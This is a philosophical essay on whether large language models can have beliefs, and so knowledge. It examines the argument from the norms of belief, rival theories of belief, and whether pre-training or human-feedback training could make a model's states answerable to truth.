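# Whether Large Language Models Can Have Beliefs, and What Follows for Knowledge and Other Epistemic Goods

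## Belief, knowledge and language models: the background to the argument

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after learning patterns from a very large amount of existing text. When a user asks one for the capital of Australia, it correctly answers "Canberra". If a person gave that answer, most listeners would assume that the person believes Canberra is the capital, and probably that the person knows it. Philosophers disagree about whether the model believes or knows this. What would have to be true of the model for it to believe that Canberra is the capital, and what more would it take for the model to know it?

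Everyday speech already applies both words to such systems. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned against the habit, on the ground that "knows" and "believes" carry philosophical baggage and encourage people to see the systems as more human-like than they are. One argument goes beyond caution, to the conclusion that the words are false of models:

1. Large language models cannot have beliefs.
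2. Knowledge and other epistemic goods require belief.
3. So large language models cannot have knowledge or those other epistemic goods.

An epistemic good is something worth having in inquiry, such as knowledge, justified belief or understanding. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is a strong claim because it means that no large language model could have beliefs, including models that don't exist yet.

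Camila Hernandez Flowerman is a philosopher at Bentley University who works on the ethics of technology and the philosophy of action. She defends a conditional form of premise 1, arguing that if either of two families of views about the norms of belief is correct, then language models, given their structure, cannot have beliefs or intentions. Someone who thinks that belief has no norms can accept this conditional and still hold that models have beliefs. Premise 2 needs its own defence from the theory of knowledge, because the conditional covers beliefs and intentions but not knowledge.

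The link between knowledge and belief can also be used to argue that models have beliefs: they seem to know a great deal, and knowing something requires believing it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call this the easiest way to argue for beliefs in language models, but reject it as too simple. They point out that people can learn from a dictionary, or learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though the dictionary and the snow only carry information and don't know anything. A user who learns from a model that Canberra is the capital of Australia may likewise be learning from something that carries information without knowing it. The objection challenges the assumption that a correct answer is enough to show that whatever produced it has knowledge, but it does not challenge premise 2.

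### Belief

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than ordinary English speakers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it as roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case or regard it as true. Belief in this sense need not involve doubt or faith, and it does not require attention. People believe that they have heads, for example, but seldom think about it. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses, so an English sentence and its German translation can express the same belief. The difference between a sentence and a proposition matters for the exchange about Canberra because the model outputs a string of characters, and the dispute is over whether any attitude to a proposition lies behind it.

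People can take many attitudes to one proposition. A resident of Sydney may want Sydney to be the capital of Australia, a novelist may imagine that it is, and a teacher may suppose that it is during a lesson. Of these attitudes, wanting is the easiest to distinguish from believing. A false belief should change to match the world, whereas an unsatisfied want can be satisfied only if the world changes to match it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* describes this contrast using the standard term, direction of fit.

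Supposing and imagining are harder to separate from belief, since they also involve treating a proposition as true, and a supposition can guide behaviour much as a belief does. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, distinguish belief by two features. First, people form and drop beliefs in response to evidence, while they keep an assumption for as long as it is useful to their inquiry or argument. Second, a belief is correct if and only if it is true. A novelist who imagines that Sydney is the capital of Australia makes no mistake, but a traveller who believes it does make one, even if the belief does no harm. The first feature describes how attitudes form and change, while the second is a norm, or standard, for belief, and philosophers dispute how substantial that norm is.

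Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0, for certainty that a proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. Philosophers disagree about how credence relates to plain belief. For example, someone who holds one ticket in a large lottery may be almost certain of losing and still not treat the matter as settled.

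### Knowledge and other epistemic goods

According to the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. A person knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia if and only if this is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Belief here means outright belief, which is close to having settled the matter and is more than a fairly high credence. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. A quiz contestant who picks Canberra over Sydney by tossing a coin, and comes to believe the result, has a true belief but not knowledge.

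Cases like those Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963 show that the analysis's three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge, because a justified belief can be true by luck, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock. These cases do not affect premise 2, which depends on belief being necessary for knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), most epistemologists still hold that each condition is necessary, although a few, including Colin Radford, have argued that people can know things they do not believe.

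A looser sense of "know" may fit the Canberra exchange better. The philosopher John Hawthorne, in an example that appears in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, imagines someone asking how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. We would naturally count the students who answer "Vienna", without asking whether their answers are justified. A model that answers "Canberra" would pass the same test. But this looser sense of "know" still requires true belief, even though it doesn't require justification. The questioner can assume that the students believe their answers, whereas under premise 1 the model doesn't believe its answer.

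Philosophers also disagree about what justification consists in, and the answer affects whether a model could count as having justified beliefs. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on matters internal to the believer, such as the evidence the believer has. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to yield a high proportion of true beliefs. A model that accurately answers questions about capital cities looks like a promising candidate on the reliabilist view, but only if its answers express beliefs.

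Premise 2 is more secure for some epistemic goods than for others. Justified belief requires belief by definition, but a person can apparently have good reason to believe something without believing it. For example, someone might ignore excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous. Epistemologists therefore distinguish propositional justification, which is having sufficient reason to believe something, from doxastic justification, which belongs to a belief that someone holds in the proper way. The claim that understanding requires belief needs a separate argument.

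### How a language model works

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe such a model as an artificial neural network: layers of simple connected units, with a number, or weight, on each connection. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, written

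P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

To produce an answer, the system selects a probable next token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. When it produces "Canberra" this way, the probability it assigns is that of the word coming next in the text. Treating that probability as a credence in a proposition about Australia requires further argument.

Between input and output, each layer of the model computes a set of numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. Activations change with each text the model processes, while the weights stay fixed after training. Activations matter to the debate because researchers can record and alter them, and so look for something belief-like inside the model without relying only on its answers.

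The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, the network processes a vast collection of websites, books, articles and code, often trillions of words, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. If asked for Australia's capital, it might answer or it might produce more quiz questions. Post-training turns the base model into a conversational system. Developers train it further on selected examples of prompts and good responses, and then on human rankings of its responses, to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. For the most advanced models, they add a stage that trains the model to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

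Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model pre-trained to predict tokens does only that, and so cannot do anything as sophisticated as reasoning. The inference overlooks post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Their point does not establish that models have beliefs, but it does mean that a defender of premise 1 who starts from how models are built has to explain why that structure excludes belief. Naming the training task is not enough.

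Users often interact with more than the network itself. A deployed assistant may combine a model with a search tool, databases and a memory that keeps notes between sessions. If a user asks about Australia, the assistant might look up the answer, store it and use it a week later to plan a trip. The model alone maps a sequence of tokens to a set of probabilities. An argument that the model alone cannot have beliefs does not automatically apply to the assistant, just as a fact about one part of the brain is not automatically a fact about the person.

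### Theories of what believing is

Representationalists hold that believing Canberra is the capital of Australia means having an internal state that represents Canberra as the capital and plays the right role, for example by being available for inference and planning. On this view, a language model would have this belief only if something in its weights or activations had that content and played that role.

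Dispositionalists hold that believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia is being disposed to act and react as if it were true. Someone who believes it will tend to assent when asked, rely on it in making plans, and show surprise on learning otherwise. One correct answer from a language model would be weak evidence of these dispositions, and a model that answered "Canberra" to one phrasing of the question and "Sydney" to another would be a doubtful case.

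Interpretationism holds that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it is part of the best explanation of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett, one of the view's two best-known defenders, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess-playing machine would have beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it were a simpler way to predict its moves than working through its program.

An imaginary alien in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how these theories differ. Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist, and nobody has any idea what is inside his head. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines and football based on what he does and would do. Representationalists will want to know whether he has the right internal states. Researchers can inspect every number inside a language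 model, so its internals are not hidden as Rudolfo's are. But the dispositionalist case for belief is weaker for a model than for Rudolfo in one respect, because some dispositionalists count private reactions, such as feeling surprised, among the dispositions that make up a belief, and a model's fluent text is poor evidence of feeling.

Older discussions treated thermostats and chess computers as believers only on a strongly dispositional view of belief, or in a borrowed sense of the word. In their Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) argue that this assumption may not hold for language models, which might count as believers on a wider range of theories if their capacities to represent are complex enough.

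A philosopher can combine most accounts of belief with a norm of truth, or decline to. The norm adds one necessary condition, that a state is a belief only if it is defective when false. Some representationalists can easily add this condition because they think of a representation as a state with the function of tracking some feature of the world, and anything with a function can malfunction. But for someone who accepts the norm, evidence that a model represents the world is not enough by itself to show that it has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but still ask whether any of them is a belief, since imagining also represents things and is not defective when false.

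## The argument from the norms of belief

Hernandez Flowerman's argument about language models depends on what kind of norm, if any, belief has. The abstract of the paper sorts accounts of belief into three families:

- No-norm views deny that belief has any norms, in any sense.
- Mere constitutivism, Hernandez Flowerman's own term, allows that there may be a norm of belief, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense.
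- Normativism gives belief a norm in some stronger sense, for instance one about what people ought to believe.

According to the conditional, models cannot have beliefs or intentions if either of two families of views, mere constitutivism or normativism, is correct. The abstract contains no argument against no-norm views. It also does not imply that models would have beliefs if a no-norm view were true, since they might lack beliefs for some other reason.

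The argument is ambitious because it covers two families. Philosophers have disputed since the early 2000s how substantial the norm of belief is. If the conditional is true, they can decide whether models can have beliefs without settling that dispute. But the argument then has to work even for the least substantial norm that a mere constitutivist would accept.

The abstract gives the classification and the conclusion, and says that the obstacle lies in the structure of the models, but it does not set out the steps in between. A natural reconstruction has two premises:

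- The constitutive premise: a state is a belief only if the norm of belief applies to it.
- The structural premise: given how language models are built, the norm of belief applies to none of their states.

Together these premises entail that no state of a language model is a belief. A norm can apply to something that fails to meet it, as a speed limit applies to a speeding driver. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing whether the norm of belief applies with whether it is met, since people have many false beliefs, which violate the norm but are still beliefs. So a model's mistakes are no evidence for the structural premise. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a defender of the premise has to say that no state of the model violated the norm of belief, because the norm never applied.

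The conclusion also covers intentions, but the three families of views are about belief, so the argument needs something to connect the two. Perhaps intending depends on believing. It is hard to see how someone could intend to catch the noon train without believing that there is, or at least might be, a noon train. Or intentions may have norms of their own. Some philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, trace the norms of practical reasoning to norms that are part of what action and agency are.

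More radically, thoughts may need norms to have any content at all. On theories such as Robert Brandom's, nobody can have the thought that it is raining without knowing what would justify thinking so. If so, and if models fall outside all such norms, they cannot intend, suppose or imagine anything either. Papineau's *There Are No Norms of Belief* (2013) rejects these theories in favour of accounts that explain content by causes or history, without norms. Hernandez Flowerman's abstract leaves the connection between belief and intention open, and a reader who accepts none of these links could hold that models lack beliefs but have intentions.

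### Why belief might have a norm

Suppose a hiker is planning a Saturday walk. The forecast gives a small chance of rain, but a soaking would be miserable, so the hiker plans on the assumption that it will rain and packs a waterproof jacket. A second hiker has misread the forecast, believes that it will rain, and packs the same jacket, so the hikers' behaviour does not distinguish them. Both regard it as true that it will rain, which Shah and Velleman call "acceptance".

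The difference appears when the evidence changes. If the second hiker rereads the forecast and sees the mistake, they should give up the belief. The first hiker has known the forecast all along and can keep the assumption, because a jacket weighs little. If Saturday turns out dry, only the second hiker will have been mistaken.

The two marks of belief already described are responsiveness to evidence and being correct if and only if true. Shah and Velleman conclude that the concept of belief contains both marks, independently of each other. Velleman had earlier defended deriving the second from the first, roughly as follows. If belief aims at truth, then a true belief succeeds and a false one fails, just as an arrow fails when it misses its target, and no separate norm is needed. Shah and Velleman give up this derivation because most beliefs come from processes such as perception, in which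 nobody aims at anything. Stretching "aim" to cover any mechanism that tracks the truth does not save the derivation, because how a mechanism regulates an attitude does not settle how the attitude ought to turn out.

Their argument for including the standard of correctness starts from a fact about deliberation. Someone who hears a surprising claim from a politician may wonder, "Should I believe that?" The only way to answer is to ask whether the claim is true. Shah and Velleman use the term transparency for the way the question whether to believe a proposition gives way to the question whether it is true. Assumptions lack this feature. The hiker who asks whether to assume that it will rain can properly consider the weight of the jacket and the unpleasantness of getting soaked, and the answer may be yes even if rain is unlikely. Similarly, an offer of a thousand pounds for assuming that it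 will rain is an excellent reason to assume it. The same offer for believing it might make the hiker want to believe it, but would not help the hiker work out whether to believe it.

Shah and Velleman argue that transparency cannot be explained by the fact that beliefs respond to evidence, because no single degree of responsiveness accounts for both wishful thinking and deliberation. The organiser of a garden party may come to believe that it will stay dry partly because rain would be a disaster. If a belief had to respond to evidence alone, the organiser would have no belief about the weather, which is implausible. If a belief only has to respond to evidence to some extent, the organiser has one, but then it is a mystery why people consider only evidence when they deliberate about what to believe.

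The standard of correctness is supposed to explain why a person who asks whether to believe that it will rain looks only at the weather. In asking, the person is already thinking of the attitude as one that is correct only if it will rain. The organiser of the party never asked that question and formed the belief without using the concept of belief, so the wish could influence it.

On Shah and Velleman's account, people can form beliefs without thinking about belief or its standard, and any mechanism that tracks the truth is enough to make a state truth-directed in the sense that belief requires. Their account therefore does not rule out that a model with no concept of belief could have beliefs. An argument that models lack beliefs because they lack self-reflection would need a more demanding account of belief.

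Another part of Shah and Velleman's discussion is less favourable to models. People can affirm a proposition at will, for example when telling a story, but they cannot believe it at will. According to Shah and Velleman, affirming a proposition counts as judging it to be true only if the affirmation is aimed at getting its truth value right. A language model can produce the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in answer to a factual question or in a short story set in a schoolroom. On this view, neither output expresses a judgement unless whatever produced it was aimed at getting the facts right, and the words alone do not show whether it was.

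Critics accept that deliberation has this character more readily than they accept the explanation. One objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Conor McHugh and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, is that norms do not usually motivate people so reliably. Someone can sincerely agree that they ought to save for retirement and feel no motivation to do it, so it would be strange if the norm of belief moved everyone who recognised it, immediately and without fail.

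Steglich-Petersen also offers an explanation without a norm. On his account, believing, in the primary sense, is accepting a proposition with the purpose of getting its truth value right. A person deliberating about what to believe attends to the truth because that purpose requires it, just as a person hiding a present attends to where others will look. David Owens objected that this would make believing too much like guessing. A guesser also wants the right answer, but can weigh that goal against others, and can decide to stop thinking and guess, whereas nobody can decide to stop thinking and believe. Shah and Velleman, though they do not hold that belief literally has an aim, think this last contrast is weak because a guess is an act and a belief is a state.

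The argument from transparency therefore makes a good case that a belief succeeds by being true, but a weaker case for the further claim that believers are under an obligation. These two claims roughly correspond to mere constitutivism and normativism, although Hernandez Flowerman's abstract does not assign particular philosophers to either family.

### Belief and the rules of chess

The constitutive premise is clearest in Ralph Wedgwood's comparison of belief with games, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Some rules regulate an activity that could exist without them, as table manners regulate eating. The rules of chess constitute the game, because there would be no chess without them and part of playing chess is being subject to them. If a player's sleeve drags a bishop three squares along a diagonal, the piece ends up where a legal move might have put it, but the player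 has not made a move, legal or illegal. On Wedgwood's view, the norm of truth constitutes belief in a similar way. A state that nobody could properly assess as correct or incorrect by that norm is not a belief, even if it resembles one in other ways.

This picture could support the view that models have no beliefs. The word "Canberra" on the screen is what a believer would have written, just as the bishop is where a player might have put it. But if the norm does not apply to anything inside the model, this resemblance is not enough to show that the model has a belief.

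But chess also provides a counterexample to the idea that a system's structure alone decides whether a norm applies to it. A simple chess program has no idea of a rule, but it still plays chess. Its outputs are legal or illegal moves, and people criticise them as strong or weak. They count as moves because people have set the program to play and treat its outputs as moves. If belief worked the same way, whether the norm of truth applied to a model might depend on what people use the model for as well as on how it is built. A defender of Hernandez Flowerman's conclusion would have to explain why being a believer depends less on surrounding practice than being a chess player does.

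A natural explanation is that belief is not a practice, but that reply casts doubt on the comparison. In *The Unruly Mind*, an Oxford doctoral thesis against normativism, Schnurr (2017) observes that the favourite examples of things with built-in norms, such as tennis serves and promises, are social constructions. Whether a footballer is offside depends partly on where he is standing and partly on the rules of football, whereas whether a liquid is boiling depends only on its physical condition. Schnurr thinks that believing is more like boiling. If so, no norm is part of what makes a state a belief, and the constitutive premise is false.

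Besides the analogy, Wedgwood offers an argument. Necessarily, he argues, every true belief is correct and every false belief is incorrect. Since belief could not lack this feature, he concludes that the feature is part of the essence of belief, or what it is to be a belief. Critics reply that this second step does not follow, using an example from Kit Fine. Socrates necessarily belongs to the set that contains only him. Yet belonging to that set is no part of what it is to be Socrates, and someone could fully understand what he is without having heard of sets. A feature can therefore be necessary without being essential, so the necessary link between truth and correctness is not enough to show that belief is normative by nature.

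Other philosophers focus on the concept of belief rather than its essence. Shah and Velleman, for example, claim that thinking of a state as a belief involves holding it to the standard of truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between concept and essence with bachelors and water. Being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor, so anyone who understands the word knows that bachelors are unmarried. Being H₂O is part of the essence of water but not of the concept, since people understood the word "water" long before they knew any chemistry.

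On that reading, the constitutive premise needs extra support. Suppose an engineer calls some state of a model a belief. If Shah and Velleman are right, the engineer is committed to treating the state as correct if true and incorrect if false. That is a fact about the engineer's thinking, and it leaves open whether the engineer is mistaken. Someone who judges a novelist's daydream by whether it is true does seem to misunderstand what the novelist is doing. A defender of the argument has to show that judging a model's states this way is the same sort of misunderstanding.

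### What the norm requires

Philosophers have stated the norm in several ways, and the differences affect what a system must be like for the norm to apply to it. The most modest version is the standard of correctness already discussed. A more demanding version is about what people ought to do:

You ought to believe p if and only if p.

Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2007 that this principle is useless as a norm. Papineau restates their two objections, one for each direction of the "if and only if". Read from right to left, the principle implies that if p is true, you ought to believe p. That is an absurd demand for omniscience, since there are endless truths, including the exact number of blades of grass on every lawn in the world, and nobody is at fault for having no opinion about them.

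Read from left to right, the principle implies that if p is false, then it is not the case that you ought to believe p. This sounds like a ban on false belief but isn't one. Write O for "you ought to" and B(p) for "believe p". What follows from the falsity of p is

¬O(B(p)),

which only denies an obligation to believe p. A ban would be

O(¬B(p)),

an obligation not to believe it. The two are easy to confuse, but nobody ought to whistle on the way to work, and it doesn't follow that people ought not to. The principle therefore demands far too much where p is true and nothing where p is false.

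Daniel Whiting answered in 2010 by replacing obligation with permission:

You may believe p if and only if p.

If p is true, you may believe it but do not have to, so the demand for omniscience disappears. If p is false, you are not permitted to believe it, which is the same as being obliged not to believe it, so this time the ban on false belief does follow. One can also keep the ban and drop the permission, which leaves a one-way norm.

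| Norm | If p is true | If p is false |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that p is correct if and only if p | Believing p is correct | Believing p is incorrect |
| You ought to believe p if and only if p | You ought to believe p | You have no obligation to believe p |
| You may believe p if and only if p | You may believe p | You ought not to believe p |
| If p is false, you ought not to believe p | No verdict | You ought not to believe p |

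A quiz contestant who comes to believe the right answer by tossing a coin violates neither Whiting's norm nor the one-way norm. A norm of truth therefore needs other norms, such as norms about evidence, to explain what is wrong with lucky guesses.

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss raised a problem for all the versions with "ought" or "may". A norm is supposed to guide people. But to follow the instruction to believe that it will rain only if it will rain, the hiker first has to take a view on whether it will rain, and that view is already the belief the norm was supposed to guide. Papineau agrees that the norm can't guide people directly but thinks it can guide them indirectly. Somebody who wants to avoid error can adopt more specific rules, such as believing a claim only after considering the alternatives, or only if it comes from an expert. A person can check whether a source is an expert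 before deciding whether the source is right.

The upper row of the table differs from the others in a way that matters for models, because "correct" evaluates a state, whereas "ought" and "may" are addressed to someone. We can call a belief incorrect without blaming the person who has it or supposing that they could have avoided it. An obligation needs a subject, and most people would say that the subject must have some ability to comply. So the structural premise should be easier to defend on a normativist view, where the norm is an obligation, than on a mere constitutivist view, where it may be no more than the standard of correctness.

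### Papineau's case against norms of belief

In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau denies that belief itself brings any obligation to the truth. He accepts that people often ought to seek the truth, but for moral or personal reasons. Doctors have a moral duty to find out which treatments work, and a supporter of Tottenham Hotspur has a personal reason to get the fixture list right. The doctor's duty is an ordinary moral duty, and it no more requires a special kind of norm for beliefs than the duty to drive carefully requires a special kind of norm for cars.

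He tests this on beliefs that serve no moral, personal or aesthetic purpose. Papineau says there is nothing at all wrong with having a false belief about the names of the kings of ancient Assyria if you will never act on it or mention it to anyone. He goes further with the case of John, who has an untreatable cancer but feels well, does not take the test that would reveal it, and goes on believing that he is healthy. Papineau thinks John has done nothing wrong, because the truth would only distress him and would make no practical difference to anyone.

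The obvious objection is that something has gone wrong, since John's belief is mistaken. Papineau agrees that it is mistaken in the sense that it is false. He compares calling beliefs justified or mistaken to a chess commentator calling moves good or bad. Moving the queen may be the best move, but if you don't care about winning, and winning would badly upset your opponent, it does not follow that you ought to make it. Calling a move the best judges it by the aim of winning, and calling a belief unjustified judges it by the aim of avoiding falsehood. Neither judgement creates an obligation for someone who has no reason to share the aim.

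Papineau also asks how a special obligation to the truth would combine with other reasons. If John has such an obligation, it should count in favour of taking the test, and it should be possible to weigh it against the distress. Papineau finds no sensible way to do this. Without moral or personal reasons, nothing seems to make one false belief a worse violation of the obligation than another. And if the violation has no weight, it is doubtful that it bears on what John ought to do.

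Defenders of normativism respond that beliefs would not exist without the norm, so anyone who has beliefs is already under it, even if they dislike the obligation. Papineau answers by imagining a community of "schmelievers", who have internal states with the function of tracking the truth. Perception prompts these states and the states guide action, just as with human beliefs. But schmelievers have no general requirement that the states be true, and are not sensitive to any such principle. Papineau says that even if only people who are sensitive to a norm of truth count as believers, this is a fact about how people think and classify one another. It doesn't show that schmelievers are failing to do something they ought to do.

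Schmelievers are also a problem for the argument about models, though Papineau does not discuss models in this connection. Even if normativism is correct and the structural premise is true, so that models have no beliefs, they might still have schmeliefs. A system with schmeliefs about Australia could track the facts about Australia and use them to plan a trip. Denying that it had beliefs would then be a claim about norms, and would not imply any limit on what the system can represent or do. A normativist can accept this and still insist that beliefs and schmeliefs really differ, just as playing chess differs from pushing the pieces around in the same pattern. But the argument does not support readers who take "models cannot have beliefs" to mean that nothing in a model keeps track of the world.

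Papineau explains belief's connection with truth by biological function rather than by a norm. Desires have the function of producing results, such as getting food, while beliefs have the function of carrying information that helps any desire succeed. Beliefs can do this only if they respond to evidence and not to wishes, so evolution has built people to form them that way. It doesn't follow that people always ought to do so. People can't help blinking when something flies towards their eyes, but a person who stands to win a bet by not blinking ought not to blink, if "ought" applies there at all.

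Papineau's case is strongest against an unconditional duty to avoid trivial errors. It is weaker against the standard of correctness, which he accepts only in the sense that "incorrect" means "false". This makes his place in Hernandez Flowerman's classification uncertain. Her no-norm family denies that there are norms of belief in any sense, and Papineau allows one in a trivial sense, which sounds like mere constitutivism. Yet he is also strongly inclined to reject the claim that the concept of belief implies sensitivity to norms. If he is a mere constitutivist, few philosophers may be left in the no-norm family, and the conditional conclusion applies to nearly everyone. But the norm will then be very thin, and it will be harder to show that models fall outside it.

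Schnurr is hard to place for the opposite reason. She thinks belief is subject to real obligations that nobody can opt out of, which is in one sense a stronger norm than some normativists accept. But she denies that this norm is part of the nature of belief: "The mind is too unruly to be its own lawbook." On her view, a state could be a belief even if the norm did not apply to it, just as a car is still a car on a private road where the traffic laws do not apply. If she is right, the constitutive premise is false and nothing follows about models. The argument therefore needs a norm that helps to make a state a belief, and even a strong norm may not do that.

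### The missing premise about models

On a no-norm view, no premise about norms could rule out models having beliefs. A critic who holds this view would have to argue instead that models lack the right internal representations or dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both.

For mere constitutivism, the premise has to be roughly that language models, given how they are built, have no states that are correct if and only if some proposition about the world is true. One argument for this premise appeals to pre-training. Suppose that a base model receives the first half of a web page of popular myths and continues it with another myth. The continuation is a successful prediction of text even though it is false. Hofweber and colleagues test whether language models have beliefs by asking whether any of their states is defective merely because it represents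 the world falsely. If predictive success is the only standard that applies to the model's states, none of them passes this test. Whether later training can add truth as a second standard is a separate question, both empirical and philosophical.

The main difficulty for this version is that the norm is thin. If "incorrect" only means "false", then any state that represents the world as being a certain way can be incorrect, and the premise is true only if models have no such states. They may have none, but that is a claim about representation, and the norm of belief does not support it. If "incorrect" means something more, so that a false belief is incorrect but a false daydream is not, then the defender has to say what else it means and why a model's structure rules that out.

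The normativist premise is that language models, because of how they are built, are not subject to the requirement to avoid false belief. According to Papineau, being subject to a requirement could mean only that it applies to the believer, or it could mean that the believer is sensitive to it, as chess players know the rules and are inclined to follow them even if they sometimes cheat. He thinks normativists need the stronger reading, because on the weaker one they only assert that belief has a special norm and don't explain how that norm is built into believing.

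The stronger reading makes the premise about models more plausible, since a text predictor is unlikely to be aware of a norm. But a two-year-old who looks for a ball under the sofa seems to believe that the ball is there, as does a dog, and neither is aware of a norm of truth. If belief requires sensitivity to the norm in this sense, then toddlers and dogs have no beliefs, and many people would sooner give up normativism than accept that. On the weaker reading, the requirement can hold for toddlers and dogs without their knowing it, but then the defender of the argument must explain why it does not hold for a language model in the same way. The explanation would have to come from the structure of the model and identify something that toddlers and dogs have and that no language model could have.

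## Whether training can make a model answerable to truth

The structural premise depends on some fact about language models that keeps a norm of truth from applying to their states. The obvious candidate is pre-training, which rewards a model for predicting text accurately whether or not the text is true.

Suppose developers pre-train a model on a corpus in which the words "The capital of Australia is" appear many times, followed by "Sydney" in 90 per cent of cases and by "Canberra" in the rest. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over the corpus. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of p and "Canberra" the remaining 1 − p, its average loss on this phrase is

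L(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where it is about 0.33. If a model instead gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, its loss would be about 2.08, and training would push it towards the wrong answer. The formula depends on how often the two words occur, not on where the Australian parliament sits.

Real text about capitals is mostly accurate, so a model that keeps track of the facts will often predict it better. But accuracy is then only a means to prediction, which is why Hofweber and colleagues argue that pre-trained models don't have beliefs. By their test, a false belief is defective even if it is useful, as when someone cooks more confidently because they wrongly believe they are the head chef of a French restaurant. The states of a pre-trained model, by contrast, are supposed to help it match the probabilities in its training data, and they are defective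 if they make the match worse.

The argument applies even to a model that represents the world. Hofweber and colleagues allow that a model may learn its data by building a world model, an internal representation of the things the text is about. But an inaccurate world model could be the most efficient way to learn the data, because it is simpler than an accurate one. In the corpus above, a state that represented Sydney as the capital would be false but would fit the data perfectly. A child who had only ever heard that Sydney was the capital would also have a state that fitted everything they had heard, but we would call the child mistaken.

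### What kind of training would be enough

Hofweber and colleagues allow that some language models may have beliefs. They think further training can make truth a standard for a model's states, and their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. If the raters reward truthfulness, this training selects internal states partly because they contribute to true answers, and being true becomes part of what those states are for.

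Giving a model a camera might also make it answerable to truth. If perception has the function of showing how things are, states that respond to it in the right way may acquire truth as their standard too. Developers could instead build in this standard from the start by pre-training a model on text chosen for its truth. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. If two companies ended up with the same text, one by checking it for accuracy and the other by buying whatever was cheapest, then on this account only the first company's model would be a candidate for having beliefs.

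The two companies' models could have identical weights, which is awkward for an argument based on how models are built. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept a similar consequence of their theory of representation. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. The two networks would respond to any prompt in the same way, but on this theory only the trained one would have states about things in the world, because only its states have the right history.

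If a model's history determines whether a norm of truth applies to it, then its structure alone can't settle the question. Hernandez Flowerman writes that models cannot have beliefs "given their structure". A defender could read "structure" broadly enough to include training, but the premise would then have to hold for every kind of training that developers might use, including the kinds that Hofweber and colleagues think are enough for the norm to apply.

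Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy" that involves two mistakes, overlooking post-training and treating the training objective as a full description of the system. A defender who considers only pre-training makes the first. Hofweber and colleagues come close to the second when they write that all a pre-trained model does is assign probabilities to the next token. But their argument does not depend on that remark, since they allow that the model may represent the world in order to assign those probabilities. Their claim is about the standard that the model's states answer to, and a training objective is relevant evidence about that standard, just as a thermostat's purpose is relevant to what counts as a fault in it.

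Even so, one standard need not exclude another. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that language models have minds, describe a "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan was a basketball player, but it does not follow that he was just a basketball player. Similarly, a state whose function is to help with prediction might also have the function of representing something about Australia correctly.

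Hofweber and colleagues note that their own proposal faces a difficulty, because human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If all the raters thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would mark "Canberra" down, and the problem with the corpus would return later in training. They leave the difficulty open, but point out that people face a version of it too, since perception may connect us only with how things appear.

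### Functions that come from selection

Whether raters connect a model with the truth or only with their own opinions depends on what gives a state its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on the selected-effects theory, the dominant view in the philosophy of biology. According to this theory, a heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping helped past animals with hearts survive. Learning can select states within one individual in a similar way. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge.

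Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it may serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They illustrate how a model could acquire such an ultimate function with a simplified case in which judges rank the answers in each pair solely by how much truth and falsehood they contain. An algorithm then makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. This process reinforces the internal states that carry the information needed to get the facts right, so carrying that information becomes their function. A model can have states with this function and still say many false things, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood.

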